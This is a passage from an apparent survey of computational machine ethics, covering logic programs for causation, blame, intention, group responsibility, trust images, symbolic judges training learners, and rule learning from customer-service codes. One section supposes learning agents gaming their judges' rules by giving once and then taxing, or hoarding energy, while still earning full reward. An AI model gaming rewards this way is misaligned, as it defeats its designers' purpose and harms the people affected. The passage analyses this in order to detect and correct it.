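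Starting from the village, the program goes back through the plant's failure to the flow of wastewater. Its trigger is *w*<sub>s</sub> ∨ (*w*<sub>m</sub> ∧ *t*<sub>os</sub>), which means that there is wastewater from the speaker factory, or there is wastewater from the medicine factory and the treatment plant is out of service. Two minimal sets of facts satisfy it. The set {*w*<sub>s</sub>} leads back to the speaker factory, and {*w*<sub>m</sub>, *t*<sub>os</sub>} leads back to the medicine factory and to a breakdown before the story began. (Sarmiento and colleagues list all three causes as one sufficient set, although their definition yields two smaller ones. The causes are the same.)

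The answer changes if the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier. The lake is then already too polluted when the medicine factory's wastewater arrives, so the wastewater doesn't make anything true that was false before.

| Who starts first | But-for test | NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
| The speaker factory | Neither is a cause | Only the speaker factory is a cause |

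The 2017 program by Berreby and colleagues would get the second case wrong. It treats an event as causing a fact if the fact is among the event's effects and holds afterwards. The late wastewater meets both conditions, so the medicine factory would count as a cause of the polluted lake. The 2022 program adds the condition `not holds(F,T)`, which requires the fact to be false before the event.

An agent who acts first isn't always the only cause. In an example inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, three switches in parallel connect a man to a power source. One person closes the second switch. Later, another person closes the third switch at the same moment as someone else turns on the power. All three people are causes of the man's electrocution, even though the current would have reached him without the third switch. The person who closed the third switch may seem less to blame,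 because the second was already closed. Sarmiento and colleagues treat that as a question about responsibility, which the judge should take up only after establishing the causes.

### What the proof guarantees

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP program is sound (every cause it derives is a cause under their definition) and complete (it derives every such cause). If the case is described correctly, a judge that uses the program will not overlook a factory because of a programming error.

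The proof applies only to triggers that list alternatives, none of which is redundant. Suppose a programmer writes that an alarm sounds if there is smoke, or if there is smoke and a window is open. The second alternative is redundant, but the program traces every fact in every alternative that holds, so it counts whoever opened the window as a cause of the alarm.

The theorems do not show that Wright's test is the correct account of causation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The action language is deterministic, so the program cannot represent an act that only made a harm more likely. The program also does not represent what the agents knew. Wright wanted the causal question to be purely factual. In his scheme, a court first asks whether the conduct was of a kind that could make someone liable, such as negligence, then whether it contributed to the harm, and finally whether other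 causes reduce or remove the liability. The program answers only the second question.

### Causes that pass through other people

The 2017 and 2022 programs differ on whether Ben causes Ana's death if he tells Carl where she is and Carl kills her. In the 2017 program, Ben's reply gives Carl knowledge that is a precondition of the killing, so the killing is a consequence of the reply. In the 2022 program, one event can cause another only if the later event is automatic and the earlier one helped to make its trigger true. Carl chooses to kill Ana, so the causal chain behind her death goes back to him but not to Ben.

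Sarmiento and colleagues chose this deliberately. They hold that an agent's will ends the causal chain, at least for the strong kind of causation they define, and they mention the difference between euthanasia and assisted suicide as a case where the strength of the link matters. A judge also needs the weaker kind of causation, because without it Prince John could never be a cause of what his tax collectors do on his orders.

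If Ben lies, the judge has to explain why a killing did *not* happen. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia distinguish causal links between events from links found by comparing whole scenarios, such as what happened with the lie and what would have happened without it. Their account includes prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues explain as follows: an event fails to occur because something made a condition true that had to be false for the event to occur. Carl will search the house only if he doesn't believe that Ana has left town, and Ben's lie makes him believe it. The 2022 program does not yet include prevention, but Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add it.

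Omissions are harder because there is no event to trace. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, criticize logics that focus on which states a group can bring about, because they make it difficult to distinguish action from inaction. A program that names actions can at least identify the ones an agent didn't perform:

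```
let_happen(D,H) :- harm(H), averts(A,H), able(D,A), not did(D,A).
```

If Carl kills Ana, this rule picks out Ben, but also every neighbour who could have knocked on the door and distracted Carl. To decide which of them to blame, the judge needs to know what they expected to happen and what they would have had to sacrifice to act.

### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure that uses both but isn't based on ASP. They describe the world with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others, and add probabilities for what the agent is unsure about. They criticize the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues because it cannot express counterfactuals, which their measure requires.

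Let *a* be what the agent did, *a*′ an alternative and *φ* a bad outcome. The first step is to calculate how much more likely the act made the outcome:

*δ* = max(0, Pr(*φ* if the agent does *a*) − Pr(*φ* if the agent does *a*′))

The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ is then:

*δ* × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action to the agent, including effort, danger and distress. The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the cost excuses the agent. The judge repeats the calculation for every alternative and takes the highest result.

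Suppose Ben tells Carl the truth, believing that Ana has a 90% chance of dying if he does so and a 30% chance if he refuses to answer. The difference is 0.6. Telling the truth has a cost of 0, refusing has a cost of 4 because Carl may attack Ben, and *N* is 10. Ben's blameworthiness relative to refusing is 0.6 × (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.36.

Lying would reduce the risk to 20%, but Carl would be furious if he found out, so lying has a cost of 7. The figure for lying is therefore 0.7 × (10 − 7) / 10 = 0.21. The figure for refusing is higher, at 0.36, so Ben is to blame mainly for not refusing. If *N* were 100, the figures would be 0.576 for refusing and 0.651 for lying, and he would be to blame mainly for not lying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight of cost is somewhat subjective. Choosing *N* is in effect a moral judgement about how much danger people should accept for each other.

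The formula accounts for Ben's mistake about Carl. If Ben believes Carl is Ana's brother, he expects no harm from any reply, so *δ* is 0 and he is not to blame, although telling the truth was still wrong in that situation. The formula also covers omissions, because doing nothing is one of the options. If Bob can save Tom only by sacrificing his own life, *δ* is 1, but the size of that sacrifice can bring his blameworthiness close to 0.

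The judge can use the probabilities that the agent should have had instead of the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this for a doctor who prescribes a drug to a heart patient without reading its warnings. A judge would do the same for Prince John if he deliberately avoided finding out who was poor.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is less convincing. Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If the probabilities make Black certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0, even though he caused the death and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and point out that such certainty is unrealistic. But the same problem arises in the example of the two factories, which has no one like Black. If each factory's agent is nearly certain that the other will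 start production, each has a blameworthiness close to 0. The formula is essentially a but-for test with probabilities, so a judge should combine it with a test of actual causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility.

### What Ben was trying to do

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention with a counterfactual. Suppose that an outcome were going to turn out the way the act makes it turn out, whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent performed the act in order to affect that outcome. (The full definition also covers agents who have several goals.)

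This finally separates the two Bens who lie to Carl. The first values Ana's survival at 10 and lying at −1, so a lie that is sure to save her is worth 9 to him. If she were going to survive anyway, he would tell the truth, which would be worth 10, so he lied in order to save her. The spiteful Ben values fooling Carl at 5 and lying at −1, and doesn't care about Ana. Even if her survival were guaranteed, he would still lie, because the lie is worth 4 to him and the truth is worth nothing. He did not intend to save her, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no praise for good outcomes that the agent didn't intend.

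The verdict can depend on how the programmer describes the case. In the Loop Track case, the agent diverts the trolley so that it will hit a man and stop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, the agent intended the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine one without the other, so the judge again needs to know how the agent saw the situation.

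### Computing blame in ASP

To calculate Ben's blameworthiness, an ASP program needs a set of scenarios with probabilities. Each scenario needs a name so that all of them can appear in one answer set. They cannot be separate answer sets, because ordinary ASP does not attach probabilities to answer sets and a rule cannot add up results from several of them. Solvers such as clingo work with whole numbers, so the probabilities below are percentages.

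```
weight(searches,20).  weight(suspicious,10).
weight(trusting,60).  weight(harmless,10).
cost(tell,0).  cost(refuse,4).  cost(lie,7).

dies(searches,(tell;refuse;lie)).
dies(suspicious,(tell;refuse)).
dies(trusting,tell).

risk(A,P)    :- cost(A,_), P = #sum { W,S : weight(S,W), dies(S,A) }.
extra(A,B,C) :- cost(A,X), cost(B,Y), C = #max { 0; Y-X }.
blame(A,B,(P-Q)*(10-C)) :- risk(A,P), risk(B,Q), P > Q, extra(A,B,C).
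degree(A,M)  :- blame(A,_,_), M = #max { V : blame(A,_,V) }.
```

Ben considers four possibilities. Carl might search the house regardless, take a refusal as a sign that Ana is there, believe whatever Ben tells him, or mean no harm. The semicolons separate the replies after which Ana dies. For each of the three replies, the `risk` rule adds up the weights of the scenarios in which she dies, giving 90, 30 and 20. The program then derives `degree(tell,360)`. The percentages add a factor of 100 and *N* a factor of 10, so dividing by 1,000 gives 0.36.

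A full judge would derive the `dies` facts instead of listing them, by running each reply through the event calculus in each scenario. The predicates in the 2017 framework already take the simulation as an argument, so the framework can test several actions side by side. The difficulty is the number of scenarios. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that a degree of blame can be computed in time polynomial in that number, but twenty yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million scenarios, each of which needs a weight.

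### Blame that several agents share

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, take up the two-factories problem on a larger scale. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. Since no fisherman thinks his own choice will affect the outcome, the individual formula gives each almost no blame for the fish dying.

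They solve this by assessing the group first. They compare what the group did with what it could have achieved by coordinating, and take into account how much effort coordinating would have required. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, the group is very blameworthy, but if no two of them speak the same language, it is hardly blameworthy. The formula is the same as for individuals, except that it compares probability distributions that a group could bring about instead of single actions.

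They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing costs and benefits. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time. Each agent's share is the amount by which the group's blame rises when that agent joins, averaged over every possible order. For agent *j* in a population of *M* agents:

share(*j*) = Σ<sub>*G* containing *j*</sub> [(|*G*| − 1)! (*M* − |*G*|)! / *M*!] × (blame(*G*) − blame(*G* without *j*))

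The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a group's blame among its agents that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, and renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent adds at least as much blame to every group in one case as in another, the agent's share in the first case must be at least as large as in the second.

In the two-factory case, suppose each agent is certain the other will start, agreeing to stay shut would certainly have saved the village's water at an extra cost of 4, and *N* is 10. Neither agent could have prevented the harm alone, so each has a blame of 0 as a group of one. Together they have a blame of 1 × (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. Whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 0.6, so each agent's average over the two orders is 0.3.

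If shutting the medicine factory endangers patients and raises the joint cost to 9, the total falls to 0.1 and each share to 0.05. The speaker factory then benefits from the medicine factory's excuse. A judge might object that the speaker factory had no business polluting the lake, even if one could defend the result on the grounds that the medicine factory was right to start and the village would have lost its water anyway. The formula cannot account for that objection. Friedenberg and Halpern note that courts may consider how far each party departed from a legal norm, which their definition leaves out.

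Their main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. The first member thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that any group of *n* members could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100 per member. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions.

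| Member | What is different | Group's blame | Her own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Pressure adds only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | Others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Each row uses that member's own beliefs, so the individual figures don't add up to one total. The third member's blame is higher than the first's, although the group's blame is lower. When pressure on others is less effective, her own actions can matter more. The sixth member voted for the bill and still gets some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others.

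An ASP judge could calculate these shares, but it would need to know how much blame every possible subgroup bears. That means 128 subgroups for the committee and more than 10<sup>30</sup> for the fishermen, unless the program treats interchangeable fishermen alike. A philosophical objection comes from David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose taste one can't divide among the ingredients. On his view, a group can be to blame without its members' shares adding up to the whole.

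### From a verdict of wrongness to a verdict of blame

To decide whether an act was wrong in the situation, a judge needs the facts, a set of moral rules and, for theories that compare options, the other acts available. Some theories ask for more, as double effect does with intention. Everyday usage doesn't follow this division neatly either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by Fiery Cushman in which people's judgements of how wrong an act was depended largely on what the agent believed, while their judgements about punishment also depended on what the agent caused. With wrongness in the narrower sense, a verdict of blame needs these further inputs:

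- **The agent's causal role:** who performed the act, and whether a chain of events connects it to the harm that occurred. For an omission, the judge needs to know what the missing act would have prevented.
- **Other people's choices:** whether the chain passes through somebody else's voluntary act, and whether that ends the agent's responsibility.
- **The agent's expectations:** how likely the agent thought the harm was under each option, and what a careful agent would have thought.
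- **The cost of the alternatives:** how dangerous or difficult each would have been for the agent, and how far such costs excuse.
- **The agent's goals:** what the agent wanted from the act, and whether it would still have preferred the act if the outcome had been certain anyway.
- **The group's options:** what the agents involved could have achieved together, and how hard it would have been to coordinate.

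## How verdicts are used in trust, cooperation and training

Robin's verdict on Little John concerns a single gift. Before he lets Little John guard the stolen gold, Robin needs an opinion of Little John himself, based on everything he has seen him do. *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2020) extends the ethical judgement process to produce such an opinion, called an image. If the image is good enough, the judging agent trusts the other agent and can consider this when deciding whom to work with. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) describes the same model in more detail.

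### From verdicts to an image

The judging agent goes through the actions that the other agent performed over some period. An action conforms to the judge's ethics if the judge's own process finds it rightful, given what the judge knew when the action took place. If *EC* is the set of judged actions and *EC*<sup>+</sup> the set of those that conform, then:

ethicAggregation(*EC*) = Σ<sub>α ∈ *EC*<sup>+</sup></sub> weight(α) / Σ<sub>α ∈ *EC*</sub> weight(α)

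The result lies between 0 and 1, and the programmer divides this range into named bands. In the program that accompanies the model, an agent is "improper" if the result is below 0.4, "neutral" from 0.4 up to 0.6, and "congruent" above that.

Suppose Robin has seen Little John tax Paul, steal from him, and then give him money twice. Robin can weight the four acts equally or give later acts more weight. The last row shows what happens if the gifts come first.

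| Order of the acts | Weights | Ratio | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrongs, then two gifts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Neutral |
| Two wrongs, then two gifts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7/10 = 0.7 | Congruent |
| Two gifts, then two wrongs | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3/10 = 0.3 | Improper |

Boissier and colleagues suggest programming forgiveness by giving recent acts high weights. The same weights also make a judge quick to distrust an agent it has long trusted. A judge that put all the weight on the latest act would be close to playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

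The weights can also reflect how serious an act was. This is necessary because, with equal weights, an agent that gives to the poor nine times and then commits a murder scores 0.9. Giving the murder a weight of 50 lowers the score to 9/59, or about 0.15. The programmer has to choose the weights, and so decide how far good acts can offset a murder.

The ratio doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with one rightful act scores 1, and so does an agent with a hundred. An agent with no judged acts has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

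An image that uses the judge's own beliefs and principles is also as harsh as blind judgement. Giving to Peter lowers Little John's score as much as robbing Paul does. Any act that the judge lacks the information to classify as rightful lowers it by the same amount.

A moral image can be more lenient than an ethical image. An agent forms it by judging another agent's conduct against a chosen set of moral rules and a threshold on a scale from immoral through amoral to moral. If Robin sets the threshold at "amoral", acts that are harmless under his rules count in Little John's favour. An agent has only one ethical image of another agent but can have several moral images, so Robin might find Little John reliable about honesty but unreliable about generosity.

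### What trust changes

Trust in this model is a belief that the judging agent either has or lacks. The formal definition does not specify how an image leads to trust, and the program uses a simple threshold.

Once an agent believes it can trust another agent, it can use that belief in its moral reasoning. For example, a value support can state that delegating a task is responsible only if one trusts the agent who receives it. Boissier and colleagues also give a moral rule against being dishonest with agents whom one trusts to be honest. This resembles Constant's rule about lying, except that the judge uses other agents' past conduct to work out who deserves the truth.

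Judging others is an action in this model, so moral rules can apply to it. An agent might hold that it is bad to judge anybody on too few observations, or that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness. Tolerance here means keeping the moral threshold low until the judge has seen enough. For example, Robin could require only that newcomers avoid immoral acts in their first ten actions, and expect morally good acts after that. This gives newcomers a fair chance, but it also lets a malicious agent earn Robin's trust by acting harmlessly ten times.

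Robin can't tell from a poor image what went wrong. Boissier and colleagues point out that an act can fail because the two agents disagree about the good, about the right or about the situation. If Little John gives to Peter four times because he thinks Peter is poor, his score is 0. The belief `ethical_image` records whose knowledge the judge used, so Robin can also compute an image from Little John's knowledge, which gives a score of 1. Robin could then sensibly trust Little John's intentions and ask somebody else to hand out the alms.

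### Images on a simulated stock market

Cointe and colleagues tested the model on the simulated stock market where ethical agents had refused to trade shares in EDF. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier describe the first version of this market in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*. It had two ethical agents, eight speculators and ten random traders for each asset, and each agent started with a portfolio worth about €500. The ethical agents judged only their own trades, but Cointe and colleagues already had two uses in mind for judging others. An authority could monitor the traders on a market, and a fund could refuse to cooperate with unethical ones.

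By 2017, the agents could judge each other. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique*, a talk given that year by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, describes a market with six assets. After each trade, the agents receive a message and update their images of the buyer and the seller, giving every act the same weight. Boissier and colleagues report an experiment with random traders and three groups of ethical agents, each group with a different theory of the good. Under the example rules, it is moral to act in accordance with environmental values. Trading shares in a company with the FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry, promotes one of these values and is therefore moral.

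Boissier and colleagues measured how one ethical agent's scores for the others changed over time:

- Agents with the same ethics as the judge stayed at a similar score.
- Random traders that could trade only assets the judge approved of, or only assets it disapproved of, stayed at 1 or 0.
- All other agents slowly converged to a score that depended on their behaviour.

The results are as expected from the formula, so they mainly confirm that the program works. A high score can mean little, since an agent that places orders at random can get a perfect one because the programmers assigned it to the right asset. A judge that relied on scores would trust that agent as much as any in the market. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model evaluates only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and does not reason about intentions.

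The experiment also doesn't show whether trust improves cooperation, because its only reported results are the images. This market would be poorly suited to testing that, since its order book matches buyers and sellers by price and gives an agent little control over whom it trades with. A better test would let agents choose their partners and compare how they fare with and without images.

### What changes when the judge no longer uses ASP

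The market agents are Jason programs rather than ASP programs, and they run on JaCaMo, a platform for BDI agents. A Jason agent carries out plans when certain events occur. This suits a market, where new trades keep arriving and the agent has to act on its beliefs as well as draw conclusions from them.

The disadvantage is that the program keeps running totals of how many acts conformed and how many did not. If Robin finds out that Peter was poor all along, his belief about Peter changes, but the total still counts Little John's gifts against him. An ASP program could keep a record of the acts and calculate the image again from the beginning:

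```
good(J,D,S)  :- judges(J,D),
    S = #sum { W,A,T : done(D,A,T), rightful(J,A,T), weight(T,W) }.
total(J,D,S) :- judges(J,D),
    S = #sum { W,A,T : done(D,A,T), weight(T,W) }.
```

image(J,D,100*G/S) :- good(J,D,G), total(J,D,S), S > 0.
trusts(J,D)        :- image(J,D,I), I >= 60.
```

Here `J` is the judge, `D` is the agent who acted, and `rightful` contains the judge's verdict on act `A` at time `T`. For the second row of the table above, the program derives `image(robin_hood,little_john,70)`, where 70 is the ratio as a percentage. If a new fact changes one of the verdicts, the image changes the next time the solver runs, and Robin's trust may change with it. If the evidence supports two accounts of what Little John did, each answer set contains its own image, and Robin can see that his trust depends on which account is true. The drawback is that the solver has to go through the whole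 history each time it runs.

With running totals, early mistakes also affect the score for a long time. If Robin wrongly counts Little John's first four acts against him, Little John needs six conforming acts in a row to reach 0.6. After forty such mistakes, he would need sixty. Little John may never get the chance to correct the score, because an agent that distrusts another will avoid working with it and may no longer see what it does. This problem could not arise on the simulated market, where agents receive news of every trade.

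Misplaced trust could also last, because the Jason plan that Boissier and colleagues print adds a belief in trust when the image is good enough but has no step to remove it if the image gets worse. A working agent would need a second plan to remove the belief.

An agent that has seen too little of a stranger to judge him can use his reputation, which combines other agents' images of him. Boissier and colleagues note that this reputation can depend on the agent's image of its informants. If Robin listens mainly to agents he has a good image of, he will mostly hear from agents who judge as he does, and their reports may repeat his mistakes instead of correcting them.

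### Groups that trust the like-minded

Boissier and colleagues use Friar Tuck to show what happens when agents' moral rules differ. Little John thinks it is immoral to steal from the poor. Friar Tuck thinks it is immoral to steal from anyone, and otherwise has the same moral rules. If both follow their rules, Little John will find nothing wrong with Friar Tuck's record on theft, but Friar Tuck will think less of Little John every time he robs a rich man. Little John will therefore trust Friar Tuck without being trusted in return. Little John also cannot tell from Friar Tuck's record that Friar Tuck's rule is stricter, because he sees only that Friar Tuck never breaks Little John's own rule.

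An agent that works only with those it trusts therefore tends to end up among agents whose rules are the same as its own or stricter. Such a group may develop what Boissier and colleagues call a collective ethics, a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides agents in choosing joint actions. In their example, Robin and Little John notice that their ethics are similar and found the Merry Men, while the Sheriff of Nottingham recruits soldiers who agree that all stealing is immoral. A group can also write down its ethics and make compliance a condition of membership. For example, a hospital could give access to patients' data only to agents that follow the medical code.

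Members sometimes have to choose between the group's ethics and their own. *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) draws on research on human organisations, according to which people try to avoid both guilt from violating their own ethics and shame from violating the group's. They are therefore most comfortable in a group that shares their ethics. Cointe and colleagues propose including shame in their agents' decisions. This might help the hospital enforce the medical code, but it would work just as well for a group with a bad code.

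Membership of a group can also affect an agent's image. If Friar Tuck joins the Merry Men, the Sheriff can revise his judgement of Friar Tuck without seeing him do anything else. This is reasonable if joining is good evidence of what Friar Tuck will do next, but not if he joined to talk the others out of stealing.

Preferring like-minded partners is sometimes right. Investors who chose an environmental fund would not want it to entrust their money to an agent that ignores the environment. But agents with the same ethical values can rate each other highly whether or not those values are good. For example, if Prince John and his tax collectors all believe that taxing the poor is moral, they will give each other excellent scores.

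Groups can even stay apart when every agent would prefer to join together. Boissier and colleagues model the formation of teams as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to. Usually, one definition of a stable outcome applies to all agents, but in this version each agent has its own. They give a case with three agents, who could be Robin, Little John and Friar Tuck:

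| Agent | Preferences, best first | When the agent changes groups |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | All three, with Little John, alone, with Friar Tuck | He prefers the new group, and its members don't mind |
| Little John | With Friar Tuck, alone, all three, with Robin | He prefers the new group, and neither its members nor those he leaves mind |
| Friar Tuck | All three, with Robin, with Little John, alone | He would rather be alone |

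Suppose Robin and Little John are together and Friar Tuck is alone. All of them would be happier in a group of three. But Robin can only move by himself, and he prefers being with Little John to being alone or with Friar Tuck. Little John would like to leave, but Robin would mind. Friar Tuck would leave a group only to be alone, and he is alone already. So nobody moves, and the outcome is stable by the agents' own criteria. Boissier and colleagues treat this model separately from the one for trust, but the agents' preferences could come from their moral images of each other.

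### Judges that train other agents

A judge can also use its verdicts to change how the judged agent behaves. Chaput, Duval and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn high rewards. Here, judging agents that reason with logical rules send the rewards, which depend on how well each action respects a set of moral values. The idea of a symbolic judge comes from the ETHICAA project.

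The experiments take place in a simulated smart grid, an electricity network whose members can both produce and consume energy. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques et d’agents apprenants* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023) explains why Robin's method of listing every option would be impractical here. An agent choosing how much energy to consume and how much to buy, each from 0 to 1,000 watts in one-watt steps, would have more than a million combinations. The learning agents therefore treat these quantities as continuous.

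Several judges can assess the same learner by different criteria. In the energy example, one might assess fairness between households and another the effect on the environment. Because the judges are separate from the learners, designers can update either without changing the other. Chaput and colleagues also hope that people without technical expertise, such as regulators, will find it easier to work with the judges than with the learners.

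The learners adapted their behaviour to comply with the judges' rules, and did so again when the rules changed. This is an advantage over systems that learn ethics from a dataset of human behaviour, which would probably need new data and training whenever society's norms changed. Chaput and colleagues mention a survey of ten approaches to machine ethics in which only one could keep adapting. Their evidence comes from a simulator, where the programmers also wrote the rules.

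A judge used for training can often work without much of the information that a fair verdict of blame requires. A learner that uses too much energy because it misjudged the demand may not be to blame, but the reward should still discourage it from repeating the mistake.

However, a reward has to distinguish better from worse, and the verdicts of Robin's original program would reward a learner no more for giving to Peter than for robbing Paul. Combining the judges' scores can also hide differences. If a learner scores 1 for fairness and 0 for the environment, its average is 0.5, the same as if it scored 0.5 for both. Using the lowest score would distinguish these cases, but the learner would then gain nothing by improving on any value except its worst.

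Training also makes gaps in the rules more dangerous, because a learner tries many actions and repeats whatever the judge rewards. Robin's program needs only one rightful act to classify an agent as ethical, so a learner rewarded for each "ethical" verdict could give to Paul once, tax him from then on, and keep earning the reward. Similarly, if a judge on the smart grid penalized high consumption during shortages but had no rule about storage, a household could fill its batteries just before a shortage, leave its neighbours with less, and still get the highest score for fairness.

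Testing whether learners comply with the judges' rules cannot detect this, because the household complies with all of them. The experimenters would need a separate measure that does not affect the rewards, such as how long each household went without power. If it showed that some households were hoarding energy, the designers could add a rule about storage, and the results of Chaput and colleagues suggest that the learners would adapt to it.

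## Where the moral rules and the facts come from

Programmers hand-coded Robin's program with the fact that Paul is poor and a rule that makes it moral to give to the poor. A program that judges agents outside such stories has to get its facts, and often its rules, from somewhere else. Since 2019, researchers have built programs that learn moral rules from labelled cases and programs that translate text into ASP.

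### Why codes of conduct resist programming

Much of this work concerns customer service, where companies already have written codes. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, quotes one that promises correspondence that is "easy to understand, professional and accurate". A programmer can quickly write a rule against unprofessional messages, but the rule is useless without further rules defining which messages are unprofessional. Terms like "professional", "misleading" and "respectful" are open-textured, meaning they cover a wide range of situations that nobody can list in advance. Dyoub and colleagues conclude that experts cannot write the missing rules for every case. Such terms are still in use. For example, *CompliBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot violations in contact-centre dialogues, includes a guideline that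 the agent must always show empathy.

Some parts of a code are clear enough to write by hand, such as a rule that incorrect answers are unethical. Dyoub and colleagues write these in ASP and use inductive logic programming (ILP) to find the rest. ILP starts from background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*<sup>+</sup> and negative examples *E*<sup>−</sup>, and looks for a set of rules *H* such that:

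- *B* ∪ *H* entails every example in *E*<sup>+</sup>
- *B* ∪ *H* entails no example in *E*<sup>−</sup>

Earlier systems, including one for an eldercare robot, used inductive logic programming (ILP) to learn which of two actions is preferable. Here, ILP learns whether a single answer is unethical. In their 2020 overview, Dyoub and colleagues recommend ILP for ethics because examples are scarce in this field and ILP needs few of them, and because people can read and correct the rules it produces.

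### Learning a rule about slogans

In the main example, a customer asks for information about a product, and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly. This has nothing to do with what the customer wants to know, and Dyoub and colleagues consider it unethical to use a sensitive slogan as bait. They add four invented answers to make five cases:

| Answer | Sensitive slogan? | Relevant? | Label |
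|---|---|---|---|
| `environmentallyFriendly` | Yes | No | Unethical |
| `xxx`, `yyy` | Yes | No | Unethical |
| `zzz`, `eee` | No | Yes | Not unethical |

The learning program, XHAIL, works in three steps:

1. It lists the conclusions that the new rules must produce, which are the three `unethical` labels.
2. For each conclusion, it collects every permitted condition that holds of the answer. For the first answer, these are `sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly)` and `not relevant(environmentallyFriendly)`. It then replaces the name of the answer with a variable, which makes the three rules identical.
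3. It deletes as many conditions and rules as it can while still fitting all five labels.

The result, which took 1.7 seconds on a laptop, is:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

This is a sensible rule, but the five cases do not require both of its conditions. Every sensitive slogan in the table is irrelevant and every other answer is relevant, so either condition alone would fit the labels. The third step should therefore have deleted one of them. To justify keeping both, the trainer would need two more cases that are not unethical: a customer who asks about the environment and gets a relevant slogan, and an employee who makes an irrelevant but harmless remark about the weather.

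With two more scenarios, XHAIL learned three rules in 9.4 seconds. The third step took 8.8 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 for the single rule, and Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly. One new rule forbids giving a client information about another client without authorization. The other forbids giving unfavourable information about a competitor, even if it is true. It comes from a scenario in which a customer asks about a cheaper rival product and the employee replies, truthfully, that the rival company uses substandard materials. Many customers would be glad to know this. XHAIL treats every label as correct, so a judge trained on a company's labels will learn the company's ethics and also learn to protect its interests.

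### Learning one case at a time

XHAIL has to start again from the beginning whenever a new case arrives. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use a different program, ILED, which revises the rules it already has. They apply it to misleading advertising. These are the first four cases:

| What the answer does | Label | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
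| Calls the product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| Makes a claim that evidence supports | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence |
| Tells customers they will become fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

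After the first case, the only rule classifies anything an employee might say as unacceptable. A monitor deployed at that point would flag every employee, so the trainer needs to supply acceptable answers early on.

The fourth label is also a problem because it marks an answer as acceptable even though the answer exploits emotions, while Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness. A rule that fits this label cannot classify an answer as unethical only because it exploits emotions, so an employee could frighten customers as long as what he told them was true.

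Neither of these papers reports how often the learned rules give the right verdict on new cases.

### From a chat to a verdict

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built a prototype that applies such rules to customer-service chats. It monitors whoever answers the customer, human or chatbot. Suppose a customer asks about the features of ProductX and the reply is "ProductX is environmentally friendly". Six software agents, running on the JaCaMo platform, handle the exchange:

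1. The client agent passes the question to the chatting agent, which sends back the reply.
2. The text extractor copies the reply.
3. The translator turns it into the fact `environmentally_friendly(productX)`.
4. The evaluator adds this fact to its knowledge base, which already contains the rule about slogans and lists this claim as a sensitive slogan. It then runs clingo.
5. The monitoring agent notifies the chatting agent of the result.

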